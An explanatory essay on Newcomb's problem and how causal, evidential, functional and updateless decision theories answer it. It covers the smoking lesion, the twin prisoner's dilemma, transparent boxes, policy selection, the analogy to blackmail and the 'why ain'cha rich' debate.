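# Newcomb's problem and the exploitation of agents by threats and predictions

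## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do people disagree about it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose under uncertainty. An agent may take either one box or two. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and has put a large sum in one of the boxes only if it predicted that the agent would leave the other behind. Two principles of choice that usually agree give opposite answers here, and philosophers have argued since 1969 over which one to give up.

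Both principles rest on utility, a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a student wondering whether to study for an exam. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing is worth 10 to the student, the effort of studying subtracts 1, and the probability of passing is 0.8 after studying and 0.3 without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7, and not studying has 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so the student should study.

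One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Dominance reasoning needs no probabilities, but it is a safe guide only where the act makes no difference to which state obtains. A student might reason that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, so they should not study. Not studying does have the higher utility in each case, 10 against 9 if they pass and 0 against −1 if they fail. This reasoning fails because passing depends on studying. Much of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about what "makes no difference" should mean.

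### The two boxes

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a version of the problem in which an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. She has since left. The agent knows all of this except what she predicted.

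| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. According to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), he discussed it at length with physicists and philosophers, including Robert Nozick. Benford, who worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would take only the opaque box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick published the first paper on the problem in 1969. He reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but they split almost evenly over what it was, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly".

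Newcomb's problem reached a wider public through Martin Gardner's July 1973 column in *Scientific American*. His March 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's comments on the letters readers had sent in response. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed ways of cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist. The novelist Isaac Asimov would take both boxes. He fully expected to lose the million, but accepted the loss in order to affirm free will.

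### The case for one box

Someone who takes only the opaque box has very probably dealt with a predictor who foresaw this and filled it. Someone who takes both has very probably dealt with a predictor who foresaw that and left it empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

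These are conditional expectations because they weight each forecast by its probability given the agent's choice. One-boxing has a much higher conditional expectation than two-boxing, and its expectation would still be higher with a far less accurate predictor. Let *R* be the probability that the forecast is right, the same whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing has a conditional expectation of 1,000,000*R*. Two-boxing has 1,001,000(1 − *R*) + 1,000*R*, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*R*. The first is larger when 2,000,000*R* is more than 1,001,000, which means the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

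That is barely better than tossing a coin. The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times what the clear one does. The statistician Radford Neal (2026) points out in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a ratio of ten to one would raise it to 0.55.

Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation, got .5005 and saw no further puzzle. Nozick doubted that people's intuitions would follow the arithmetic when the predictor's accuracy was that low. He presumed that each of us would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, while Neal thinks many people would still take one. Both are guesses, but philosophers have since discussed the problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the argument for taking one box works even with a less accurate predictor.

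### The case for both

The rival argument, for taking both boxes, compares the two choices within each column of the table. If the million is in the opaque box, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both therefore leaves the agent $1,000 better off either way, and nothing it does now can change what the predictor already put in the boxes. Nozick suggested imagining that the far side of the opaque box is transparent and that someone has been staring into it for a week. This hardly seems like a reason to change the decision, yet whatever the onlooker sees, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

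Several of Gardner's readers answered that this argument repeats the lazy student's mistake. They argued that dominance applies only where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and here a full box is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Neither act dominates, moreover, if the two states are instead taken to be "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong". Two-boxing then pays $1,000 if the predictor was right and $1,001,000 if it was wrong, while one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and $0.

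Nozick had considered this reply in his original paper and rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also inclines them toward scholarship; T did not carry it. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball. But becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene, so he decides to play baseball and live longer. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, because no choice of career can alter who the man's father was, even though the career and the gene are not probabilistically independent. On this view, it matters whether an act influences the state, not just whether it changes our estimate of the state.

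As Nozick admitted, the example does not quite settle the matter. Whatever makes a hard case harder than an easy one may also be a reason to decide it differently. An obvious candidate here is that a predictor works out what a person will decide, whereas a gene does not. Yudkowsky and Soares build their theory on this contrast, using a similar medical example.

Philosophers have since developed the two arguments into general theories. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had done them, and an agent that follows it ordinarily takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their effects, and an agent that follows it takes both boxes.

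Wolpert and Benford think people disagree because the problem is badly specified, and each side has correctly solved a different game. In one game, the agent sets the probability of each choice, the predictor sets how likely each forecast is given each choice, and the agent does best by taking one box. In the other, the predictor sets only how likely each forecast is, the agent's choice is statistically independent of the forecast, and the agent does best by taking both. They prove that, for almost any level of predictor accuracy, the agent and the predictor cannot be playing both games at once.

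Neal objects that the second game omits the problem's defining feature, a predictor with some skill. A forecast can be correlated with a choice without being caused by it. The objection seems right, at least as a description of what two-boxers believe. Nozick noted in Gardner's column that a defender of dominance expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Such a person accepts that the predictor is good and denies only that this is a reason to give up $1,000.

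### When is it really a Newcomb problem?

Philosophers often treat the predictor as science fiction. In August 2026, Neal set out to describe one that somebody could actually build, so he had to say exactly what the problem requires. He lists thirteen conditions, a few of which matter most.

The predictor must have made its prediction and filled the boxes before the agent starts to deliberate. Nobody can change the boxes after that, and the agent has ample time to think. If the agent's deliberation could still affect the prediction, one-boxing might cause the million to be there, and the two arguments would no longer conflict. The predictor must also be part of the physical world and unable to see the future directly. The agent must know the rules and the predictor's accuracy, and must care only about the money from this single round.

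The last requirement is that the forecast tracks the choice. The predictor must be accurate about this particular agent, given everything the agent knows about itself, and not just equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers in general. Neal shows how easily this fails with a story from a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger. A game-show oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time, and she asks one contestant only whether the contestant is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Leaving the $1,000 would gain her nothing, so a follower of either theory would take both boxes in her place.

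Neal's own predictor also sorts people into categories, but more carefully. Suppose that 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% would. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 13.9% of people in the larger one. Her forecasts are then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, far above the 50.05% accuracy beyond which the arguments lead to different choices. She would have to learn the percentages by putting many people through a fake version of the problem and lying to them about her record, which would be unethical and expensive but would need no new technology.

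Whether this counts as a Newcomb problem depends on what the agent knows. An agent that knew its own category and the predictor's rule could calculate the chance that the box was full, and would learn nothing more about it from its own choice. If the categories rest on something people do not usually know about themselves, such as brain volume or a gene variant, this is still a Newcomb problem.

Neal concludes that one should take both boxes in such realistic cases. But he argues that a predictor could reach near-perfect accuracy only by simulating the agent's thoughts, and that if such a simulation would be conscious, the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the copy. Because the copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, even a causal agent would then have reason to take only one box. The answer may therefore depend on how the predictor works, which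 the usual story leaves out.

In a Newcomb-like problem, something already settled depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's reasoning. The problem need not involve boxes or money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who think alike and must each decide, without contact, whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but each one's cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too.

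### How philosophers divide

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem after more than half a century of argument. In the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, 39% of those who answered the question accepted or leaned toward taking both boxes, 31% accepted or leaned toward taking one, and most of the rest gave some other answer. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,071 people answered. Another 714, the most for any of the survey's main questions, skipped it or were not familiar enough with it.

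Specialists are much less evenly divided. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered chose both boxes and 21% chose one. Gardner's readers had favored one box by more than two to one. The sample of specialists is small, and the figures cannot show whether studying the subject changes people's minds or whether two-boxers are more likely to study it.

### From prediction to blackmail

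The disagreement matters for bargaining because a blackmailer can play the predictor's role. Blackmail here means a demand backed by a threat that would hurt both parties if the blackmailer carried it out. It is worth attempting only against a target who will pay, so a blackmailer has reason to predict the target's answer first, much as the predictor does before filling the box. Once the threat has arrived, the target can reason as the two-boxer does: the prediction is in the past, and paying is better than suffering the harm. But blackmailers look for targets who predictably reason this way, and may never threaten one who would predictably refuse. The parallel is imperfect because Newcomb's predictor gains nothing from the agent's choice, whereas the blackmailer wants money. The target also knows that the threat has come, while Newcomb's agent cannot see what the predictor put in the opaque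 box.

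## How do causal, evidential and functional decision theory reach their answers?

Under all three theories, an agent imagines performing each available act, calculates the expected utility of each imagined world, and chooses the act with the highest figure. The theories disagree about what else should change in the imagined world when the act changes. For example, when an agent that intends to take one box imagines taking two, it has to decide whether to change only the money it ends up with or also the prediction made beforehand.

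According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Joyce proved a theorem in 1999 that yields either CDT or EDT, depending on how one reads the probability of an outcome "if" the agent acts. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the theorem covers FDT as well, and their notation makes the three readings easy to compare. Let *V* be the utility of the outcome, *x* whatever the agent has observed, and *a* an act. E(*V* | …) is the expected value of *V* given what follows the bar. Slightly shortened, the rules tell an agent to choose the *a* that maximizes:

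- EDT: E(*V* | *x*, *a*)
- CDT: E(*V* | *x*, do(*a*))
- FDT: E(*V* | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*))

An evidential agent supposes it has learned that it did *a*, and updates its beliefs about everything correlated with *a*. A causal agent supposes that an outside intervention set its act to *a*, and holds fixed everything the act does not cause. A functional agent supposes that its decision procedure outputs *a* when given the input *x*, and holds fixed everything that does not depend on that output.

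### EDT: conditioning on the act

Conditioning on an act means updating on it as ordinary evidence. The probability of a state given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, so any correlation between them affects the result, whatever its source. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning favors taking one box, with an expected payoff of $990,000 against $11,000 for taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the first figure as $999,000 in one place.

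Evidential decision theory conditions on an act by dividing by its probability, which is impossible when that probability is zero. An evidential agent that is already certain it will take both boxes cannot calculate the value of taking one, so it takes both. Its choice can therefore depend, oddly, on its prior belief about what it will do.

### CDT: intervening on the act

Besides probabilities, the causal rule needs a map of what causes what. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied a standard way to draw one. Each variable is a point on a graph, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to the agent's act and to the prediction, from the prediction to the contents of the opaque box, and from both the contents and the act to the payout.

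Pearl's do-operator performs surgery on this graph. To evaluate do(one box), the agent sets the act to "one box" and deletes the arrow that runs into the act from the predisposition. It then follows the arrows leading out of the act and recalculates whatever they reach, which here is only the payout. Everything else stays as it was, including the probability *p* that the opaque box is full. The two options are then worth:

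- One box: 1,000,000*p*
- Both boxes: 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever *p* is, so a causal agent does not even need to estimate it.

The surgery resembles random assignment in a trial. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that one could gather the evidential figures by watching similar agents choose. To get the causal figures, an experimenter would have to assign the choices at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. One-boxers would be far richer in the observational study, but in the randomized trial the people told to take both boxes would come out $1,000 ahead on average. Both results would be correct, and the dispute is over which should guide someone about to choose.

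CDT is older than Pearl's graphs, and philosophers have formulated it in several ways. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker proposed replacing the probability of a state given an act with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that state would obtain". Lewis later used "dependency hypotheses", each of which fully specifies whether and how the things an agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The agent averages over these hypotheses, and the weight it gives each one does not change with the act it is considering. In Newcomb's problem there are in effect two hypotheses, "the million is there whatever I do" and "the million is missing whatever I do", and two-boxing is better under each.

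These versions agree about Newcomb's problem, but the line between causal and evidential probability may be less firm than it looks in the formulas. In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco (2025) argues that an agent's confidence in conditionals like Stalnaker's collapses into ordinary conditional probability once we account for how the agent would update on having acted. Her argument relies on assumptions that both defenders and critics of the classical theory accept. It applies to versions of CDT that use such conditionals, which is one reason to state the theory with an explicit causal graph instead.

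### FDT: intervening on the decision procedure

An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are beliefs and goals. Other systems may compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who reads 7,336 on one display can be nearly sure that the other shows the same. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function.

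Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator had given a different answer, a scribe copying it down would have written something different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

Newcomb's predictor has an accurate model of the agent, so in effect she runs the agent's procedure ahead of time. The functional agent's graph therefore has arrows from the procedure's output to both the act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both" makes it 1% likely. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the evidential agent's, but the functional agent's calculation changes only what depends on its procedure, while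 the evidential agent's changes everything that correlates with its act.

A functional agent agrees that the box was full or empty before it began to think, and that no signal travels back in time. But it holds that it can't sensibly imagine its procedure giving a different answer while an accurate model of the same procedure gives the old one. This also answers the objection that an agent who predicts it will take one box, and so is 99% sure the million is there, should then take both. To imagine taking both, the agent must imagine its procedure returning "both", and in that case the box is probably empty.

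The argument from dominance depends on the same choice of what to hold fixed. Two-boxing dominates if the agent holds the prediction fixed, but does worse than one-boxing if the agent holds fixed the link between prediction and procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance cannot decide neutrally between the theories, since each has its own version of it. They are right that dominance is not an independent argument for CDT. It does not follow that all the versions are equally good, and a causal decision theorist will answer that only one of them reflects what the agent can still affect.

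### Where EDT and FDT part: the smoking lesion

EDT and FDT give the same figures in Newcomb's problem but differ in the smoking lesion problem, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In this problem, a lesion makes some people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer, while only 1% of people without the lesion get the disease. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000, and cannot tell whether it has the lesion.

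Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent can reuse its Newcomb calculation with the labels changed. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the conditional expectation is $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the agent refrains. A causal agent also repeats its earlier reasoning, and it smokes because smoking adds some pleasure without changing the chance of cancer.

The functional agent has to draw a new graph. Unlike a predictor, a lesion does not model the agent's reasoning, so no arrow runs from the procedure's output to the cancer. The functional agent therefore smokes, though it takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal reasoning also gives some support for treating the two cases differently. If a causal agent could bind itself to taking one box before the prediction was made, it would do so, because that would make the million more likely. It would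 turn down a binding commitment to give up smoking, even before any cancer developed, because that would not improve its health.

Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defense, which Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke gives it no more. An evidential agent that knows its own desires can then smoke. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the same reasoning leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of the choice and the prediction. An agent that knows those beliefs and desires learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice.

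The defense requires agents to know themselves well. Agents may not know what they want or how their desires lead to choices, and a predictor may understand an agent's decision-making better than the agent does. An evidential agent could smoke and take one box without inconsistency if introspection revealed the lesion but not everything the predictor saw.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deters the agent from smoking would not exist. In one simpler replacement they propose, an agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, in which case it must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes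 the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, and would look like a loss of $900. So the evidential agent takes the $1, which makes its belief true. Causal and functional agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

Neal's predictor relies on something like a gene variant, which resembles the lesion much more than it resembles a second calculator. Under FDT, an agent should therefore apparently take both boxes, unless the people the predictor studied to set her percentages reasoned as the agent does. So FDT recommends taking one box when the predictor models the agent's reasoning, but not necessarily whenever the predictor has a good record.

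### Dependence without causation: the twin

In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, the two people from the earlier case who think alike are in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis observed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

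A causal agent sees that her choice cannot affect her twin's, so she defects for the extra $1,000. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because her cooperation would be strong evidence that her twin cooperates too. A functional agent cooperates because the same decision procedure produces both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which takes the causal side, calls cooperating here "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does nothing to bring one about.

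The disagreement between CDT and FDT can be stated exactly when the agents are computer programs. MacDermott and colleagues describe two agents with identical source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for each. Suppose we ask what would happen if one agent's instructions were different. We could imagine changing only that agent's compiled copy, which leaves the other's alone, or imagine that the source code compiles differently wherever it is used, which changes both. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causation physical and the second logical, and describe FDT as a version of CDT that uses logical causation.

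The argument for cooperating can also hold when the twin is imperfect. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) use a dilemma with smaller payoffs, in which both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. They think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who is sure to match one's choice 90% of the time, since cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating has the higher expected value only if the opponent matches more than 75% of the time, compared with 50.05% for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent always defects, because it values cooperating at 2*p* and defecting at 2*p* + 1, where *p* is the chance that the opponent cooperates.

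When game theorists test whether a player could do better, they usually assume without comment, as the causal agent does, that changing that player's policy leaves everyone else's unchanged. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead states explicitly how the players' policies are related. Under its definition, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even in a dilemma played once, but this depends on which relation is assumed. Neal argues that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor match for the standard Newcomb problem and that, given the usual assumptions about the players' motives, the right choice is to defect. Cooperation is easiest to justify between identical programs, and much harder to justify between two people who merely went to the same school and read the same books, because it is unclear how much of their reasoning is shared.

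### When both boxes are transparent

In these problems, an evidential agent does at least as well as a functional one whenever a predictor or a twin is involved. This changes when the agent can see the result of the prediction before it acts. In a version of Newcomb's problem from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

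Causal and evidential agents now reason alike. They can see the million, so its probability is 1 whatever they do, and they take both boxes to get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time usually predicts this, so they rarely see a full box.

A functional agent instead uses the observation to identify which output to vary, namely what its procedure returns on seeing a full box. It does not hold "the box is full" fixed in every world it imagines, because that output affects whether the predictor fills the box at all. Let *q* be the probability that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty.

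If the procedure returns "one box", then 99% of the time the predictor foresees this and the agent gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time she errs and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000 with probability *q*. The expected payoff is $990,000 + $10*q*. If the procedure returns "both", then 1% of the time the predictor errs and the agent gets $1,001,000. The other 99% of the time the agent faces an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability *q*. The expected payoff is $10,010 + $990*q*, which is at most $11,000. The functional agent therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even when it can see the $1,000,000 in the other box.

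Many people who accept one-boxing in the original problem balk at this. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story from Derek Parfit. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take them to the city only if they will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once safe in the city, the passenger gains nothing by paying, just as the agent with two full boxes gains nothing by leaving one. Yet many people think it is rational to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these people may be responding to a sense of moral debt to the rescuer. The comparison therefore shows that intuitions about such cases are unstable, but not which intuition to keep.

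Their other argument is that an evidential agent would pay to wear a blindfold in front of the transparent boxes, because it takes only one box when it cannot see inside them and both when it can. It is uncomfortable for a theory of rational choice if its followers expect to be harmed by learning a true and relevant fact.

The wording of the problem can make a correct prediction impossible. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if she expects the agent to take one box, but the problem doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent could then resolve to take one box if the million is missing and both if it is there, so any forecast she acted on would be wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor forecast the agent's rule for responding to what it sees. Predicting how the agent would respond to seeing a full box is a special case.

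### Choosing a policy before looking

A policy is a rule that states what the agent will do for each thing it might observe. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem allows four policies, and each has a definite value before the agent looks in the boxes.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
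| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

An agent that uses policy selection chooses the best policy, a rule that gives an action for each possible observation, and then follows it whatever it observes. An agent that chooses acts one at a time observes first, rules out the possibilities inconsistent with what it saw, and picks the act that is best given the remaining ones. The two methods usually agree because what the agent observes usually doesn't depend on how it would respond. They differ when someone has predicted the response and arranged the observation accordingly, as when a blackmailer threatens only people who would pay.

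Soares and Fallenstein argue that policy selection can only help. Whenever it is best to respond to observations in the ordinary way, the best policy is to do so, but an agent that always chooses after observing cannot always imitate the best policy. They assume that we should judge an agent by its average result over everything it might have seen. An agent that cares only about the situation it is in, as a causal agent facing two full boxes does, will not accept that standard.

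David Gauthier argued for choosing among global policies in 1994, and Christopher Meacham proposed a similar procedure in 2010. In 2009 Wei Dai published updateless decision theory on the forum *Less Wrong*, so named because the agent settles on a policy before it updates on its observations. Soares and Fallenstein find two separate ideas in Dai's theory. The first is policy selection, and the second is that the agent should vary the output of its algorithm wherever the algorithm runs, which is also the central idea of FDT.

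MacDermott and colleagues distinguish the two ideas by considering every combination of them. Their "updateless" agents choose a decision rule while ignoring the current observation. Choosing a rule is not enough on its own, because an agent that has already conditioned on a full box will still favor a rule that takes both boxes. "Updateful" agents choose an act based on what they have seen, as ordinary EDT and CDT require. The table gives their results for three problems and adds the smoking lesion, where the entries follow from the rules above if one sets aside the tickle defense.

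| Theory | Newcomb | Smoking lesion | Twin dilemma | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Refrain | Cooperate | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes | Smoke | Defect | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | Smoke | Cooperate | One box |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Refrain | Cooperate | One box |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Smoke | Defect | One box |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Smoke | Cooperate | Both boxes |

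An updateless causal agent (fifth row) takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without relying on logical dependence, because it intervenes on its decision rule, and that rule causes the predictor's forecast. It still defects against its twin, because its own rule doesn't cause the twin's rule. So FDT gets its answer to the transparent problem from ignoring the observation, and its answer to the twin dilemma from logical dependence. Someone could reasonably accept one of these ideas and reject the other.

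Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation of FDT varies only the output for the current observation and holds the responses to other observations fixed. They say they prefer the version that chooses whole policies, but as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

### The map that FDT needs

The functional agent bases all its answers on a graph that shows what depends on its procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the graph for each problem by hand. They offer no general method for drawing one, and call this lack perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. MacDermott and colleagues write that we cannot yet say, "even in principle", how functional agents could find out what they need to know.

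Part of the difficulty is the problem of logical counterfactuals. If a function returns "cooperate" for a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6,288 + 1,048 is necessarily 7,336. Asking what would happen if it returned "defect" means asking about an impossible world, and it is hard to say which other truths of logic and arithmetic should change too.

Soares and Fallenstein examine two attempts to solve it. The first extends Pearl's graphs to include algorithms. A reasoner would have to recognize when two physical objects run the same algorithm, even if one is disguised or written in another programming language. It would also have to handle partial matches, such as an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time, and other agents who rely on rough models of the agent. No known procedure does this in general.

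The second attempt replaces the graph with mathematical proof. It treats the environment as a program that computes an outcome and contains the agent's program. Starting with the best outcome, the agent goes through the policies and looks for a proof that if its program outputs a given policy, the environment yields that outcome. It chooses the first policy that has such a proof. If none does, it moves on to the next-best outcome. The method accounts for every copy of the agent automatically, since any valid proof must take the copies into account.

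Searching for the policy with the highest provable payoff can give the wrong answer when the search evaluates another program. Suppose a program always outputs "low" in an environment that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". One can prove that the program does not output "medium". In standard logic a false premise implies anything, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. The search may then report "medium" as the best policy. Soares and Fallenstein explain that this cannot happen when the search evaluates its own choice, because a proof that it would never pick some policy would lead it to pick that policy. The method also requires an idealized machine that can tell whether a proof exists, and it has trouble in environments with any randomness.

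Yudkowsky and Soares consider the gap technical rather than philosophical. They argue that people manage to think about how others predict them, so workable shortcuts must exist. Soares and Fallenstein, in an earlier paper, are less confident and allow that questions about logical counterfactuals may not even be meaningful. The gap matters little in the standard problems, where the twin's similarity to the agent is stipulated. It matters more when an agent has to judge for itself whether a stranger has really modeled its reasoning, as a target of blackmail usually must. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using updateless EDT to avoid the problem, since it needs only correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in questionable cases like the smoking lesion.

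### How much does the theory itself affect the prediction?

Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (June 2026) approaches the missing dependence from statistics. He complains that authors often declare one theory better than another without saying what "better" means. His definitions use structural equations, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus an independent random term. He adds two variables to the usual model, one for the decision theory an agent follows and one for the agent's beliefs about its situation. He then compares theories by the average utility people would get if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given theory.

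Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this measure if the agents' beliefs are correct and a theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition. In his model, the agent's decision theory causally influences the prediction, since a predictor may pick up signs of how the agent thinks. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the agent follows CDT instead of EDT. A causal agent gains the small sum *x* but loses the large sum *z* with additional probability Δ, so CDT comes out ahead only if Δ is less than *x*/*z*, which is 0.001 with the standard sums.

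The evidential agent's threshold of 50.05% accuracy is the same number in another form, since it requires the probability of a two-boxing forecast to be more than 0.001 higher among those who take both boxes than among those who take one. This difference is a correlation, while Δ is a causal effect, and the two can differ widely. Neal's predictor, who is right about 77% of each group, produces a difference of 0.54, so an evidential agent takes one box. But if she relies on a gene variant, changing someone's decision theory does not change her forecast, so Δ is zero and CDT agents get $1,000 more on average than EDT agents. If the forecast follows the theory with 99% accuracy, Δ is 0.98 and EDT agents get $979,000 more on average.

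Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which an agent maximizes its own expected utility rather than the average for its population. This helps when an act benefits some people and harms others. In Newcomb's problem, it leads to two-boxing and, on his assumptions, does exactly as well as CDT.

Sjölander's model does not close FDT's gap. It assumes that an agent's decision theory causally affects the prediction, and gives no way to discover whether it does. It also leaves out FDT and covers only single choices by agents who do not interact, so it cannot yet handle bargaining. It does make a vague question about predictors testable in principle, because an experiment could change how people decide and check whether the forecasts change too. A causal decision theorist could accept any result of that experiment and still take both boxes, because Sjölander's measure ranks theories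 by how people would fare if someone had imposed them before the prediction, and the agent facing the boxes chooses after it.

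## Does ending up poorer show that taking both boxes is irrational?

Both sides agree that people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis reported that one-boxers sometimes taunted two-boxers like him with the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The argument behind the taunt is that a rational way of choosing should leave people better off, and two-boxing foreseeably leaves them worse off, so two-boxing is irrational.

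Two-boxers do end up poorer. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, they average $101,000, while one-boxers average $900,000. Greene (2018) notes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that comparing winnings assumes the agent's beliefs about the predictor are accurate, because Nozick described only what the agent believes. Both sides normally make this assumption.

It is harder to defend the step from two-boxers ending up poorer to their being irrational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the "expected return" in this argument is an average conditional on the choice, which is what an evidential agent maximizes. Anyone who defines rational choice as maximizing this average has assumed EDT. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. The proposed explanation is that one-boxers are richer because they choose well and two-boxers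 choose badly. A causal decision theorist can then accept that one-boxers end up richer but explain it differently.

### The causal reply

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early version of CDT in 1978, gave the standard explanation, which is that irrational people will get rich if someone very good at predicting behavior pays well for predicted irrationality. Lewis and Joyce agreed, though Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", because the irrational choice does not cause the reward. He held that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, since "there were no millions to be had" when they chose, and that they took all the money there was.

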